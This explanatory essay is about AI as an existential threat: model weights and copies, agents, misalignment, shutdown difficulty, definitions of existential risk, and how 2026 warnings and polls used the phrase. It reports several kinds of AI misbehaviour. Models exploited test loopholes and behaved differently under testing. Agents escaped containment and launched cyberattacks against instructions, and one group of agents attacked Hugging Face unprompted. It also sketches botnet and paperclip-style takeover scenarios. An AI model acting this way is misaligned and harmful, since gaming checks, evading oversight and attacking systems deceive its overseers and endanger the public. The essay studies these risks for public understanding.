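# AI as an existential threat, and how a system out of control could be contained

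## Background: advanced AI systems and the worry about control

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds programs for tasks once thought to require a human mind. The most capable of these programs write software, answer graduate-level science questions and carry out long jobs on a computer with little supervision. Many researchers worry that such a program could one day act against its operators' wishes and be very hard to stop. People often call this an existential threat, a phrase used for anything from human extinction to the loss of a way of life. How hard the program would be to stop depends a good deal on what it physically is and where it runs.

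### Models, weights and copies

A general-purpose AI model is a program that can do many kinds of task. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science for policymakers, lists examples such as producing text, images and video and performing actions on a computer. Developers build a network of simple processing units in layers and feed it an enormous quantity of text, pictures and sound, rather than writing out the model's behaviour as rules. Whenever the network makes a mistake, the training software adjusts the strength of some of the connections between the units. These strengths are numbers called the model's weights. This first stage of training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then refine the model, often through reinforcement learning, rewarding the outputs they like and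 penalising the ones they don't.

The developer ends up with a file of numbers. Nobody can yet read the file and tell how the model will behave in a new situation, so developers mostly find out by testing. The file can also be copied, and anyone who has it and enough hardware can run the model.

The public uses a larger product built around the model. GPT-5, for instance, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and software that screens content. This matters for control because some of the safeguards are in the surrounding software, and a person who runs the model's weights on their own does so without them.

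Running a model takes far less hardware than training it. *Train once, deploy many*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips, while running a single copy takes a few dozen. At that ratio, the chips that trained a model could then run roughly a thousand copies of it at once.

The copies run in data centres, which are buildings full of chips and the equipment to power and cool them. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, the chips used by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, drew about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023. By the end of 2025 they drew 1.9 gigawatts, enough for roughly 1.5 million average American homes. OpenAI uses that capacity for research and to serve around a billion people.

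Estimates of how many copies of an AI system could work at once vary widely. In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) estimated that OpenAI had the computing power for tens of millions of "digital workers", though only on a narrow set of tasks. They compared this with a cruder method, which divides the roughly 10²⁵ operations OpenAI's chips could perform in a day by the number a human brain performs. On one common assumption, a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, or close to 10²⁰ a day, which gives about 100,000 workers, some 500 times fewer. The gap is so wide that neither number deserves much trust, but even the lower one would give a single company a workforce as large as the population of a fair-sized town.

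### Agents and what they can do

An agent is an AI system that takes actions over many steps with little human direction, whereas a chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one. Developers build an agent by surrounding a model with extra software, known as scaffolding, which gives it tools such as a memory, a web browser and the use of a computer. The user states a goal in ordinary words. The model proposes a step, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the job is done or the agent gets stuck. The same model can power a chatbot or an agent, and the difference lies mostly in the tools and permissions it is given. With these, an agent can delete a file or make an unwanted purchase by mistake, while somebody may notice a chatbot's mistake before acting on it.

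By late 2026 agents do very well at work that a computer can check automatically, such as programming and mathematics, and less well at work that needs judgement. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, rates the difficulty of a task by how long human testers take to finish it. Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence stops before December 2025, reported that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks of about half an hour, a figure now well out of date. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original data showed the length of task agents can complete doubling every four months, or growing eightfold in a year. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded that the abilities that matter for AI research are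 also getting harder to measure. Models did poorly on the update's tasks that call for judgement. METR's staff did not find a single AI-designed test of AI systems useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR (2026) had earlier judged Claude Mythos 5.2, a model from the company Anthropic, a substantial step up on checkable tasks but probably unable to automate AI research fully. (Anthropic had the chance to review and edit that summary.) At Epoch AI, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on the group's own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. This unevenness is limited comfort to anyone worried about control, because agents are strong at programming, the skill most useful for breaking into other computers.

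### Misalignment and the off switch

A misaligned system is an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. The standard illustration predates modern AI. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. The owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. The factory works as programmed, but the owner wanted profit, and higher productivity, which usually increases profit, did not do so in this case.

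Reinforcement learning can easily lead to the same mistake. Suppose a developer who wants working code rewards a model whenever its code passes a set of automatic checks. Code that exploits a flaw in the checks earns the same reward as code that works, so training may strengthen either behaviour. Bengio and colleagues found that during 2025 models became more likely to exploit loopholes in developers' tests and to distinguish tests from real use. The second change is more of a problem for developers, because those who rely on tests before release may see good behaviour that does not continue in real use.

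Most misalignment is only a nuisance. A factory owner who notices a problem in the warehouse can close the factory, and the natural reply to worries about AI is that somebody can always switch the system off. This is a good reply for one machine in one room, provided somebody notices the problem in time.

A commercial AI service is harder to shut down than a program on a single computer. Its copies may run on many sites, some of which may belong to other companies that rent out computing power. The operator can still shut down every copy, since it holds the weights and controls access to them, but someone must have the authority to give the order, and the order must reach every site. Everyone who depends on the service then loses it at once, including customers who have built it into their own products. That disruption gives people a reason to wait for clearer evidence, and the problem may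 grow while they wait.

When developers release an "open-weight" model, anyone can download its weights, so the model has no central operator. Bengio and colleagues point out that such models "cannot be recalled once released". Users can also remove the safeguards more easily and run the model where nobody monitors it. Most households don't own enough chips to run a large model, but a great many companies, universities and governments do. Much the same would be true of a secret model if someone stole its weights.

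### From Butler to the present

The worry about losing control of machines is much older than AI. In June 1863 a New Zealand newspaper, The Press, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter in which the English writer Samuel Butler argued that people were creating their own successors. Machines were improving far faster than animals or plants, he wrote, and in the end people would be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. He expected machines to treat people kindly, because they would still need people to build and repair them. He nevertheless called for the destruction of every machine, and added that if this had already become impossible then "the mischief is already done". The letter is at least half a joke, but its last point is serious and applies to any technology that people depend on too much to switch off.

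Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped to found computer science, discussed the control of intelligent machines on BBC radio in May 1951. His talk was one of a series in which the speakers disagreed about a remark by the nineteenth-century mathematician Ada Lovelace that a machine can do only what people know how to order it to do. The physicist Douglas Hartree accepted the remark and told listeners that a computer follows its program literally and blindly, as Jones (2004) recounts in *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines*. Turing replied that the people giving the orders need not know what the consequences will be. He said that people might keep intelligent machines in their place, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", but that even so the species ought to feel greatly humbled. He thought the danger was remote, and expected it within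 the next thousand years if it came at all.

The American mathematician Norbert Wiener made the worry more practical. He pointed to a program that learned to beat its own programmer at checkers after 10 to 20 hours of play. His main concern was speed. An off switch is useful only if the operator knows when to use it, and with a machine that works faster than people can follow, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". This argument requires only a fast machine, a badly chosen goal and an operator who finds out late. The machine does not have to resist anybody or have anything like a will of its own. Wiener advised people to be quite sure, before starting such a machine, that its purpose is the one they really want.

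On 23 September 2026, Yoshua Bengio told the UN Security Council that AI agents from leading companies had in recent months escaped their containment and launched cyberattacks, against instructions (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). Bengio is a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a winner of the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing. He also chairs the International AI Safety Report, the closest the field has to an agreed statement of the evidence.

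That report originated in a summit that governments held at Bletchley Park, England, in 2023. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* records that the UK government commissioned the 2026 edition. A secretariat in the UK's AI Security Institute supports the work. More than 30 people write the report, advised by a panel from over 30 countries and international organisations, including China and the European Union. The writers have full discretion over the content. They write for policymakers but make no specific policy recommendations. Instead, they try to help governments with what they call the "evidence dilemma". Acting early may lock in measures that don't work, while waiting for proof may leave the public exposed. The 2026 edition covers evidence from before December 2025, so it predates the incidents that Bengio described to the Security Council.

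A separate UN scientific panel has described much the same dilemma. The panel warned in a press release, quoted in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), that by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late to act. Bengio co-chairs that panel too, so the agreement between the two bodies counts for somewhat less than it would if they were independent.

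Arguments about AI as an existential threat tend to mix up three separate questions. The first is what people mean by the phrase "existential threat" and whether it is useful. The second is what would have to happen for people to lose control of an AI system, and for that to end in catastrophe. The third is what anyone could do about a system that was out of control. Someone who finds talk of extinction silly may still want a tested way to shut down a data centre in an emergency, while someone who thinks extinction quite likely may doubt that any switch would help.

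## What "existential" means when applied to a threat

In everyday English, an existential threat is anything that might end something's existence. Dictionary.com's entry for *existential threat* covers living things, countries, ideologies and businesses. A recession can be an existential threat to small shops, and in 2019 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, used the word "existential" for Senator Elizabeth Warren's plan to break up his company. Dictionary.com's editors think the phrase began to spread between the 1960s and the 1980s, perhaps because of nuclear weapons, and that its use rose sharply in the 1990s and early 2000s. By 2019 it was so common, especially in talk about the climate, that it helped them choose "existential" as their word of the year.

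Somebody who calls AI an existential threat may be thinking of the human species, of democracy or of their own job as a translator. Philosophers wanted a stricter definition than this loose usage, which doesn't require speakers to say what would cease to exist or whether it could ever come back.

### Extinction, collapse and lost potential

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, sorted risks by how many people they affect (one person, a group or everyone) and how badly. He called a harm "endurable" if its victims can recover or find ways to cope, and "terminal" if it kills them or cripples them for good. A stolen car is personal and endurable, while genocide is local and terminal. An existential risk is both global and terminal, because the bad outcome would either annihilate the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".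 "Terminal" is confusing here because people can survive a terminal disaster, and IEET's *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* fairly calls the usage idiosyncratic.

A decade later, Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) reworded the definition to cover any risk that threatens the "premature" extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life, or the lasting destruction of its potential for "desirable" development. The word "premature" matters because humanity cannot last for ever, if only because the universe will eventually run down. *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, by the philosopher Hilary Greaves, explains that an extinction that came only then would not be a catastrophe in any sense relevant to a decision. The word "desirable" calls for a value judgement, and Bostrom accepts that the concept of existential risk is partly evaluative. People could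 therefore argue for centuries about whether a surviving civilisation had wasted its potential, whereas anyone can check whether a species has died out.

Toby Ord, another philosopher, offered a simpler scheme in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. The 2025 paper *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, by Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, draws three outcomes from it: human extinction, a permanent collapse of civilisation, and a permanent dystopia.

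Bostrom and Ord define an existential threat by the permanence of the harm, not by the number of deaths. A thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, which Bostrom quotes, gives much of the reason. Parfit compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everyone. Most people think the biggest difference is between peace and the war that kills 99%. Parfit thought the difference between 99% and 100% was very much bigger, because killing everyone also prevents everything that might have come afterwards.

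Bostrom calculates that if the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, it has room for 10¹⁸ years of human life, or about 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. That is more than a million future people for every person alive today, so cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth 10⁸ lives. This calculation counts a life that may never begin as much as one already under way, which many people reject. They can still care about extinction for other reasons, such as loyalty to a shared human project, but they have less reason to treat it as incomparably worse than a disaster that kills billions.

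A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large harm from which humanity could still recover. Bostrom's examples include a world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style Reich that lasts a decade, and he adds that "endurable" does not mean acceptable. Extinction risk is narrower than existential risk, which covers premature extinction but also catastrophes that could leave billions of people alive.

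### A bid for emergency powers

Scholars of international security ask what a speaker gains by calling a threat existential. In *Securitization and Desecuritization*, the Danish political scientist Ole Wæver compared saying "security" to making a promise or a bet, where saying the words performs the act. A government that calls something a security problem claims a special right to use whatever means it thinks necessary to block it. Rulers can easily exploit this for their own purposes, and Wæver saw no simple way to prevent that. He also doubted that activists help themselves by presenting every serious problem, including environmental damage, as a matter of security, because the word still suggests defence against an enemy and gives the state a large role.

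In *Security* (1998), Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde turned the idea into a general theory of a process they called securitization. Somebody presents an issue as an existential threat to something people value, and so asks for the issue to be taken out of normal politics. The attempt succeeds only if the audience accepts the claim, in which case the government can justify emergency measures that it could not have taken otherwise. The threat need not be military. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) lists the five sectors in which the three scholars looked for this pattern: military, environmental, economic, societal and political.

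The theory does not address whether a threat is real. A critic who shows that a warning fits the pattern has shown that the warning, if people accept it, will change who gets to decide and under what rules. The warning may still be true, because an accurate warning can also be a bid for emergency powers.

The theory is weakest in its account of the audience. *‘Securitization’ revisited*, a review of research in the field, reports complaints that nobody has specified who must accept the claim or how an observer could tell that they had. In 2003, for example, Tony Blair, then Britain's prime minister, did not persuade the public to support invading Iraq, but he got Parliament's formal agreement, which was what he needed to act.

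Early work in this tradition dealt mostly with states. Buzan and Wæver later studied "macro-securitisations". Hobson (2023) notes in *Existential security* that in some of these the thing in danger is the planet or all of humanity. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* applies the theory to AI.

### One sudden event or many smaller harms

Philosophers also disagree about how an existential catastrophe would come about. Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) distinguishes two routes. The first is decisive AI risk, in which an abrupt, large-scale event causes extinction or an unrecoverable decline. Accounts of this risk usually involve a superintelligence, meaning an AI more capable than people. In the best-known example, a superintelligence given the goal of making as many paperclips as possible kills people because they might switch it off, or because it can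 use the atoms in their bodies.

With an accumulative risk, smaller harms build up over years and weaken society's ability to recover, until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made sensible public debate almost impossible. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, governments watch their citizens constantly, and the world economy has split into rival blocs. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Shaky financial markets crash, people who trust nothing they read cannot organise a response, and regional conflicts grow into wars. None of the earlier harms would have caused this collapse alone. Kasirzadeh presents the story as a thought experiment and does not estimate how likely any of it is.

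Kasirzadeh presents the decisive view as the conventional one and quotes Ord, who describes an existential catastrophe as "a single decisive event". This is true of Ord but a little unfair to the older literature. Bostrom's 2002 paper already included slow catastrophes, as *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) points out. He called them "whimpers", in which a civilisation gradually and irrevocably loses the things it values. Kasirzadeh adds the mechanism, in which many separate harms weaken the same society and make each other worse.

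The obvious objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity or its prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and gives the example of COVID-19, which began in one region and disrupted economies everywhere. This is a good reason to expect a collapse to spread, but not to think that the survivors would never rebuild. The pandemic is also an awkward example, since most of the world was back at work within a few years. Bostrom wrote in 2013 that a believable story of permanent collapse has to explain why recovery would not occur. The 2040 story does not really explain this, so it describes a catastrophic risk rather than an existential one. Kasirzadeh does allow for a weaker version of the hypothesis that is limited to catastrophic risk.

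Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh answers that the complexity is realistic, and that governments should watch for early signs of instability, much as financial regulators do. But the paper does not identify where the dangerous thresholds lie. Until someone finds them, a government could not tell how close its society was to collapse.

Other researchers have nevertheless adopted the distinction. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) places mass unemployment, the concentration of power and "enfeeblement" under accumulative risks. Vredenburgh, in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, uses the distinction to argue that people who debate AI safety consider too few of the ways a threat could unfold. But the meaning of "accumulative" has already begun to shift. Kasirzadeh treats accumulative risk as one kind of existential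 risk, while *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) uses the term for harms that grow out of repeated daily use of AI, and treats them as a separate type of risk that deserves attention just as existential risk does.

### Four test cases

The sudden death of every human being would be existential under all of the definitions, but they differ on milder cases. In the table, "security studies" means Wæver's test, under which a threat is existential if it could end a state's existence as a self-governing unit.

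| Case | Everyday phrase | Bostrom and Ord | Extinction only | Security studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A disaster kills a tenth of humanity, and the rest recover | Yes, loosely | No | No | For some states |
| People live comfortably but never again have a say | Arguable | Probably, depending on values | No | Yes |
| A state loses its independence | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| An industry disappears | Yes | No | No | Only if it endangers the state |

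A disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would kill about 800 million people, roughly ten times the toll of the Second World War. Bostrom would still class it as endurable if humanity recovered. But people living through the disaster would not know that recovery was coming, and Bostrom measures risk by what people have reason to believe at the time. On that approach, the prospect of such a disaster carries some existential risk if nobody can rule out a permanent collapse. Kasirzadeh would add that the survivors would be weaker when the next shock came. People have to distinguish catastrophic threats from existential ones before the outcome makes the difference clear.

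The case of comfortable people with no say is the hardest of the four and the most relevant to AI. It resembles Samuel Butler's picture of kindly machines keeping people as people keep horses and dogs. Nobody dies, so it is not an extinction risk. For Wæver, it is as clear a case of an existential threat as there could be, because every state has lost its power to govern itself, although no government is left that could claim emergency powers in response.

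Whether a future counts as existential if people are contented but have permanently lost self-government depends on which of Bostrom's papers one reads. In 2002 he counted a harm as terminal if it permanently denies people the chance to live the kind of life they aspire to, and gave permanent enslavement as an example. Anyone who aspires to self-government would say that losing it forever fits this definition. In 2013 he required the outcome to be "dismally" flawed, so that only a small part of the possible value is ever realized. Someone who cares only about happiness might not consider a future with billions of contented people dismal. It also matters whose potential is at stake. Bostrom means all intelligent life that began on Earth, which could include conscious machines, so a future in which they flourished and people lived as their pets might count as a success. Kasirzadeh follows Ord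 in referring to humanity, which makes it much harder to call that future a success.

Wæver and Bostrom define "existential" very differently. Wæver treats the threat of conquest as existential even if every citizen would survive it, because the sovereign state is what has to survive. Bostrom treats the loss of a state's independence as local, however badly it goes for the people who live there, and he says the same even of a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan. Neither definition is mistaken, but an audience can misunderstand a politician who calls a threat to the state "existential" and think the survival of the species is at stake.

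The disappearance of an industry is existential only in the everyday sense. Bostrom classes even a national recession as a local, endurable risk. An industry's leaders can ask for emergency help, but to pass Wæver's test they would have to persuade the government that the industry's collapse could bring down the political order. A country's only food producers might be able to do that, but its travel agents would not. Kasirzadeh's hypothesis makes the case slightly stronger, because losing many industries at once is one of the harms that might add up to an existential catastrophe.

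Writers on AI seldom keep these meanings apart. Swoboda and colleagues found critics and believers equally at fault. Among the critics, the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini moves in one book between lethal weapons, individual deaths and structural violence without clearly separating them. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, used "existential threats", "doomsday scenarios" and "long-term risks" interchangeably at the time of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. Among the believers, Yoshua Bengio seems to use "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" to mean the same thing in a 2023 article. A widely cited overview of catastrophic AI risks by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues uses both "catastrophic" and "existential" without explaining the difference. These few prominent examples show that the confusion exists on both sides, but not how common it is.

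Swoboda and colleagues propose reserving "existential risk" mainly for extinction, since that is what most people in the AI debate are arguing about. This would make the arguments easier to follow, but an AI could then take permanent control of a healthy, well-fed humanity without that counting as an existential catastrophe.

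## How public figures, media and polls use the phrase about AI

The best-known public warning about AI is a 22-word sentence that the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published on 30 May 2023. Its signatories say reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside other dangers to whole societies such as pandemics and nuclear war.

The statement became famous largely because of who signed it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton also signed, as did the two researchers who wrote the standard textbook on AI. The leaders of Meta did not. In *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, an overview for the Associated Press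 (AP), Veiga (2026) counts more than 350 researchers and executives among the signatories.

The sentence gives no probability or date, does not explain how AI might kill everyone, and proposes no policy. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the organisers kept it short because people find it hard to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and they wrote in a preamble that a brief statement might overcome this. Because it is so brief, somebody who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand can sign it alongside somebody who puts it at one in two. The signatures show that many experts took the risk seriously in 2023, but not how large any of them thought it was.

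The word "extinction" is clear and has its ordinary meaning in this statement. The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war is less clear, because most pandemics and many nuclear wars would be catastrophic but not existential on Bostrom's scheme. The press release's headline also makes a stronger claim than the signatories agreed to, since it puts the risk from AI "on Scale with Nuclear War". The signatories agreed that both risks deserve priority, which doesn't imply that they are equally likely or equally bad.

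### The warnings of September 2026

The next big wave of warnings came mostly from inside Anthropic. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned on 8 September 2026 and explained why on X. His post had over 150 million views when Fortune (2026) wrote about it two days later. Two colleagues still at Anthropic then backed him publicly. Evan Hubinger leads its alignment science research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Samuel Marks, who said he was writing in a personal capacity, leads a team that works on overseeing AI systems. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development.

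The four men described different outcomes on different timescales.

| Speaker | What could happen | When | Sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon | AI "could kill us all" | By the end of the decade | Extinction |
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans, with a probability above 10% | Within the next decade | Extinction |
| Marks | "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)" | In the next few years | Existential risk, roughly as Bostrom defines it |
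| Amodei | Misaligned agents take over the internet | In 6 to 12 months | Catastrophic risk |

The researchers' words come from Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), which reprints part of each post. None of those passages contains the word "existential", which journalists supplied. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026), for example, describes the companies as pursuing "a technology that poses existential risks to humanity".

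Coxon and Marks mostly made claims about their colleagues. Coxon wrote that "the people building AI" earnestly believe it could kill everyone, and that executives who sound calm in the press express fear in private. Marks added that more senior employees tend to be more worried. Outsiders can't easily check either claim. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) describes a July 2026 letter that provides some indirect support. In it, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked for tools to deliberately slow the pace of automated AI development. But people can want such tools without expecting extinction, so the letter shows little more than widespread unease.

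Coxon was also vague about how everyone would die. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* quotes his forecast of "superhuman systems that can hack anything" and acquire real power and resources. The forecast describes what such systems could do, but not why they would use those abilities to kill people or whether anyone could stop them.

Amodei's warning was more specific and much milder. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) starts from an incident in which a group of OpenAI's agents attacked another AI company, Hugging Face, without anyone asking them to. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small, but he argues that more capable agents with the same faults could have caused "catastrophic damage". He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers under one controller,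 and possibly cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Even $900 billion is less than 1% of what the world economy produces in a year. A loss on that scale would be terrible, but people would recover from it. Amodei adds that the damage would keep growing if AI became more powerful without better safeguards, so he may well see the botnet as an early stage of something worse. But his 6-to-12-month deadline is for the botnet. Combining that deadline with Hubinger's outcome gives human extinction by the following autumn, which neither of them predicted.

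### Hype, share sales and the White House

Critics of Anthropic and OpenAI said, in Axios's summary, that the companies exaggerate the power of their products to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that favours large firms. The timing made the charge plausible, because both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic had filed confidentially in June, and Nolan reported in September that it hoped for a valuation approaching $2 trillion. OpenAI was preparing its sale at a valuation of more than $1 trillion.

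This explanation fits Coxon badly. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had resigned two months before any of his shares would have vested, and so had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. Giving up that money is good evidence that he meant what he wrote, but it isn't evidence about whether he was right or about the motives of the people who stayed.

The share sales also create a more formal kind of warning, because American law requires a company going public to publish a prospectus describing the risks to investors. Nolan notes that these might include existential risks. Such a passage would be weak evidence of what managers expect, since lawyers tend to list every danger they can think of. Investors can sue more easily over a risk the company hid than over one it disclosed.

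President Trump rejected the warnings. PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports that on 13 September he blamed them on "negative forces" that he did not identify, though he accepted that AI needed some regulation. He also said he did not want to give up America's edge over China. Soon afterwards, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026), he described attempts to limit the technology as part of a "SICK conspiracy" and himself as a sufficient guardrail against rogue AI. CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026) quotes him as saying that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT".

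Trump's reply also invokes a threat. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, explains that Trump sees leadership in AI as a central part of the contest with China. Hubinger was worried about the human species, while Trump was worried about the position of one state, which is the sort of danger that Wæver and his colleagues studied. A person could accept both worries, but they support opposite policies, since a slowdown that reduces the danger to the species may increase the danger to the state.

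His government has since done more than this language suggests. In the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) credits the White House with setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. He also cites a White House accord on superintelligence that recommends industry-wide steps similar to Anthropic's earlier agreement to admit outside evaluators.

Other politicians took the warnings seriously but used softer words. Chris Van Hollen, a Democratic senator, wanted to "pump the brakes" until there were rules to prevent "grave harm". Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) quotes "grave harm" below a much more alarming headline. The phrase could mean almost anything, from lost jobs to extinction, which helps a senator who needs votes from colleagues with different fears.

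### How the news reports changed the warnings

Hubinger's estimate changed as it spread. He wrote that he personally thought there was a more than 10% chance that AI would kill everyone within the next decade. Veiga's report gives the figure as exactly 10% and attributes it to Coxon. Sputnik's *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), a Chinese-language report by the Russian state news agency, attributes it to two Anthropic employees. Axios quoted Hubinger correctly, but its opening line said all three researchers warned that AI could destroy humans "this decade", whereas Hubinger's period runs to 2036.

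These mistakes are small and understandable in a story written overnight. Together, though, they made one man's guess look like a shared finding with an earlier date.

Veiga's article is careful in other ways. Veiga writes that "No one knows" how reasonable the fears are, and separates AI that escapes control from AI used by criminals or hostile states. But the article also moves between a threat to humanity's survival, the "downfall of civilization", the subjugation of the human race, and a disease that kills most of the world's population. Not all of these would be existential by Bostrom's definitions, but the article gives readers no reason to notice the difference.

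Headlines about opinion polls changed in a similar way. In mid-September Politico, an American news outlet, published a poll in which people rated the risk of AI destroying humanity. The Express Tribune's headline, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), matches the question. Common Dreams's headline described people as fearing the risk, and Landymore (2026) described them as terrified in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. But people can see a moderate risk in something, such as driving or surgery, without being terrified of it.

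These examples all come from a few weeks in one autumn, mostly from stories about the same few posts. They show how the phrase's meaning shifts, but only a much larger sample of articles could show how often.

### What the polls measured

The polling firm Public First carried out Politico's survey online from 13 to 15 September, starting the day after Amodei's essay appeared. In the fullest breakdown, published by Sputnik, 17% of respondents thought it almost certain that AI would destroy humanity, 46% rated the risk as high or moderate, 15% saw a small risk, 7% saw none and 15% didn't answer. The widely reported figure of 63% combines the first two groups, so it includes people who think the risk is only moderate as well as those who are almost certain.

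Voters for both parties were worried. *Anket* (2026), from the Turkish state news agency Anadolu, reports that 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% of those who voted for Trump called the risk moderate. But these figures fit the overall result only if they include everyone who rated the risk moderate or higher.

There are signs that this poll measured more than a brief reaction to the news. The Center for AI Safety cited a poll in 2023 in which a similar share of Americans, 61%, believed that AI threatens humanity's future, though the wording was different and the similarity may be partly luck. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares answers about the end of humanity over the same three years and finds that the main change was political. The share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while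 the share of conservatives hardly moved, from 45% to 44%.

Answers depend a good deal on whether people rate a danger alone or compare it with another. At the end of September, the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73% of Americans very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. When asked which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so.

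These results are consistent. It is easy to say that one is concerned about something, and a person can be concerned about ten dangers at once. When asked to choose, most Americans name other people as the main danger. They may still be concerned about extinction, because a person could use AI to kill everybody. But the 73% can't all be counted as people whose main fear is a machine out of control.

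Support for caution also falls when polls ask about trade-offs. In Politico's poll, 63% saw at least a moderate risk to humanity, but only 48% wanted to pause the development of more advanced systems, while 31% wanted to continue. 43% would accept falling behind other countries if it made AI safer, and 37% would rather run the risk and keep America's lead. Some people evidently believe AI might well destroy humanity and still don't want to stop building it. That is hard to defend if they meant the first answer literally, although they might think a pause would fail or China would ignore it.

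Poll results also depend on the options offered. When Quinnipiac offered four positions on how fast American companies should develop AI, 47% chose "slow down" and only 30% wanted to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found the same preference for slowing over stopping. In an October AP-NORC poll, 64% said AI was developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). Support for a slower pace therefore appears under several wordings, while support for a full stop varies with the alternatives offered.

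Some poll questions don't name a specific danger. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that in a September survey for The Economist, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI "very serious". These figures don't separate respondents who were thinking of unemployment from those who were thinking of extinction.

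Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, so the public's agreement with the warnings does not seem to come from trust in the people who gave them.

### What a probability of doom is

Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance of extinction is a personal judgement, not a measurement. Tom's Hardware joked below its headline that the figure was slightly lower than the chance of the New York Jets, an American football team, reaching the playoffs. An analyst setting odds for the Jets can draw on thousands of games over decades, but there is no comparable record of civilisations that built superintelligent machines and whether they survived.

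Such an estimate is also nearly impossible to check. If a weather forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain on a hundred different days, anyone can check whether it rained on about ten of them, but Hubinger's forecast concerns one event. If people are still alive in 2036, that will not prove him wrong, since he thought survival more likely, and if they are not, nobody will be left to check. The number still shows that someone with close knowledge of the technology thinks the danger far too large to ignore, but it isn't reliable enough for a calculation that depends on the difference between 10% and 3%.

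Nolan cites a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers by AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop. The typical respondent gave a 5% chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe outcome. When the question specified that humans would lose control of advanced AI systems, the typical answer rose to 10%.

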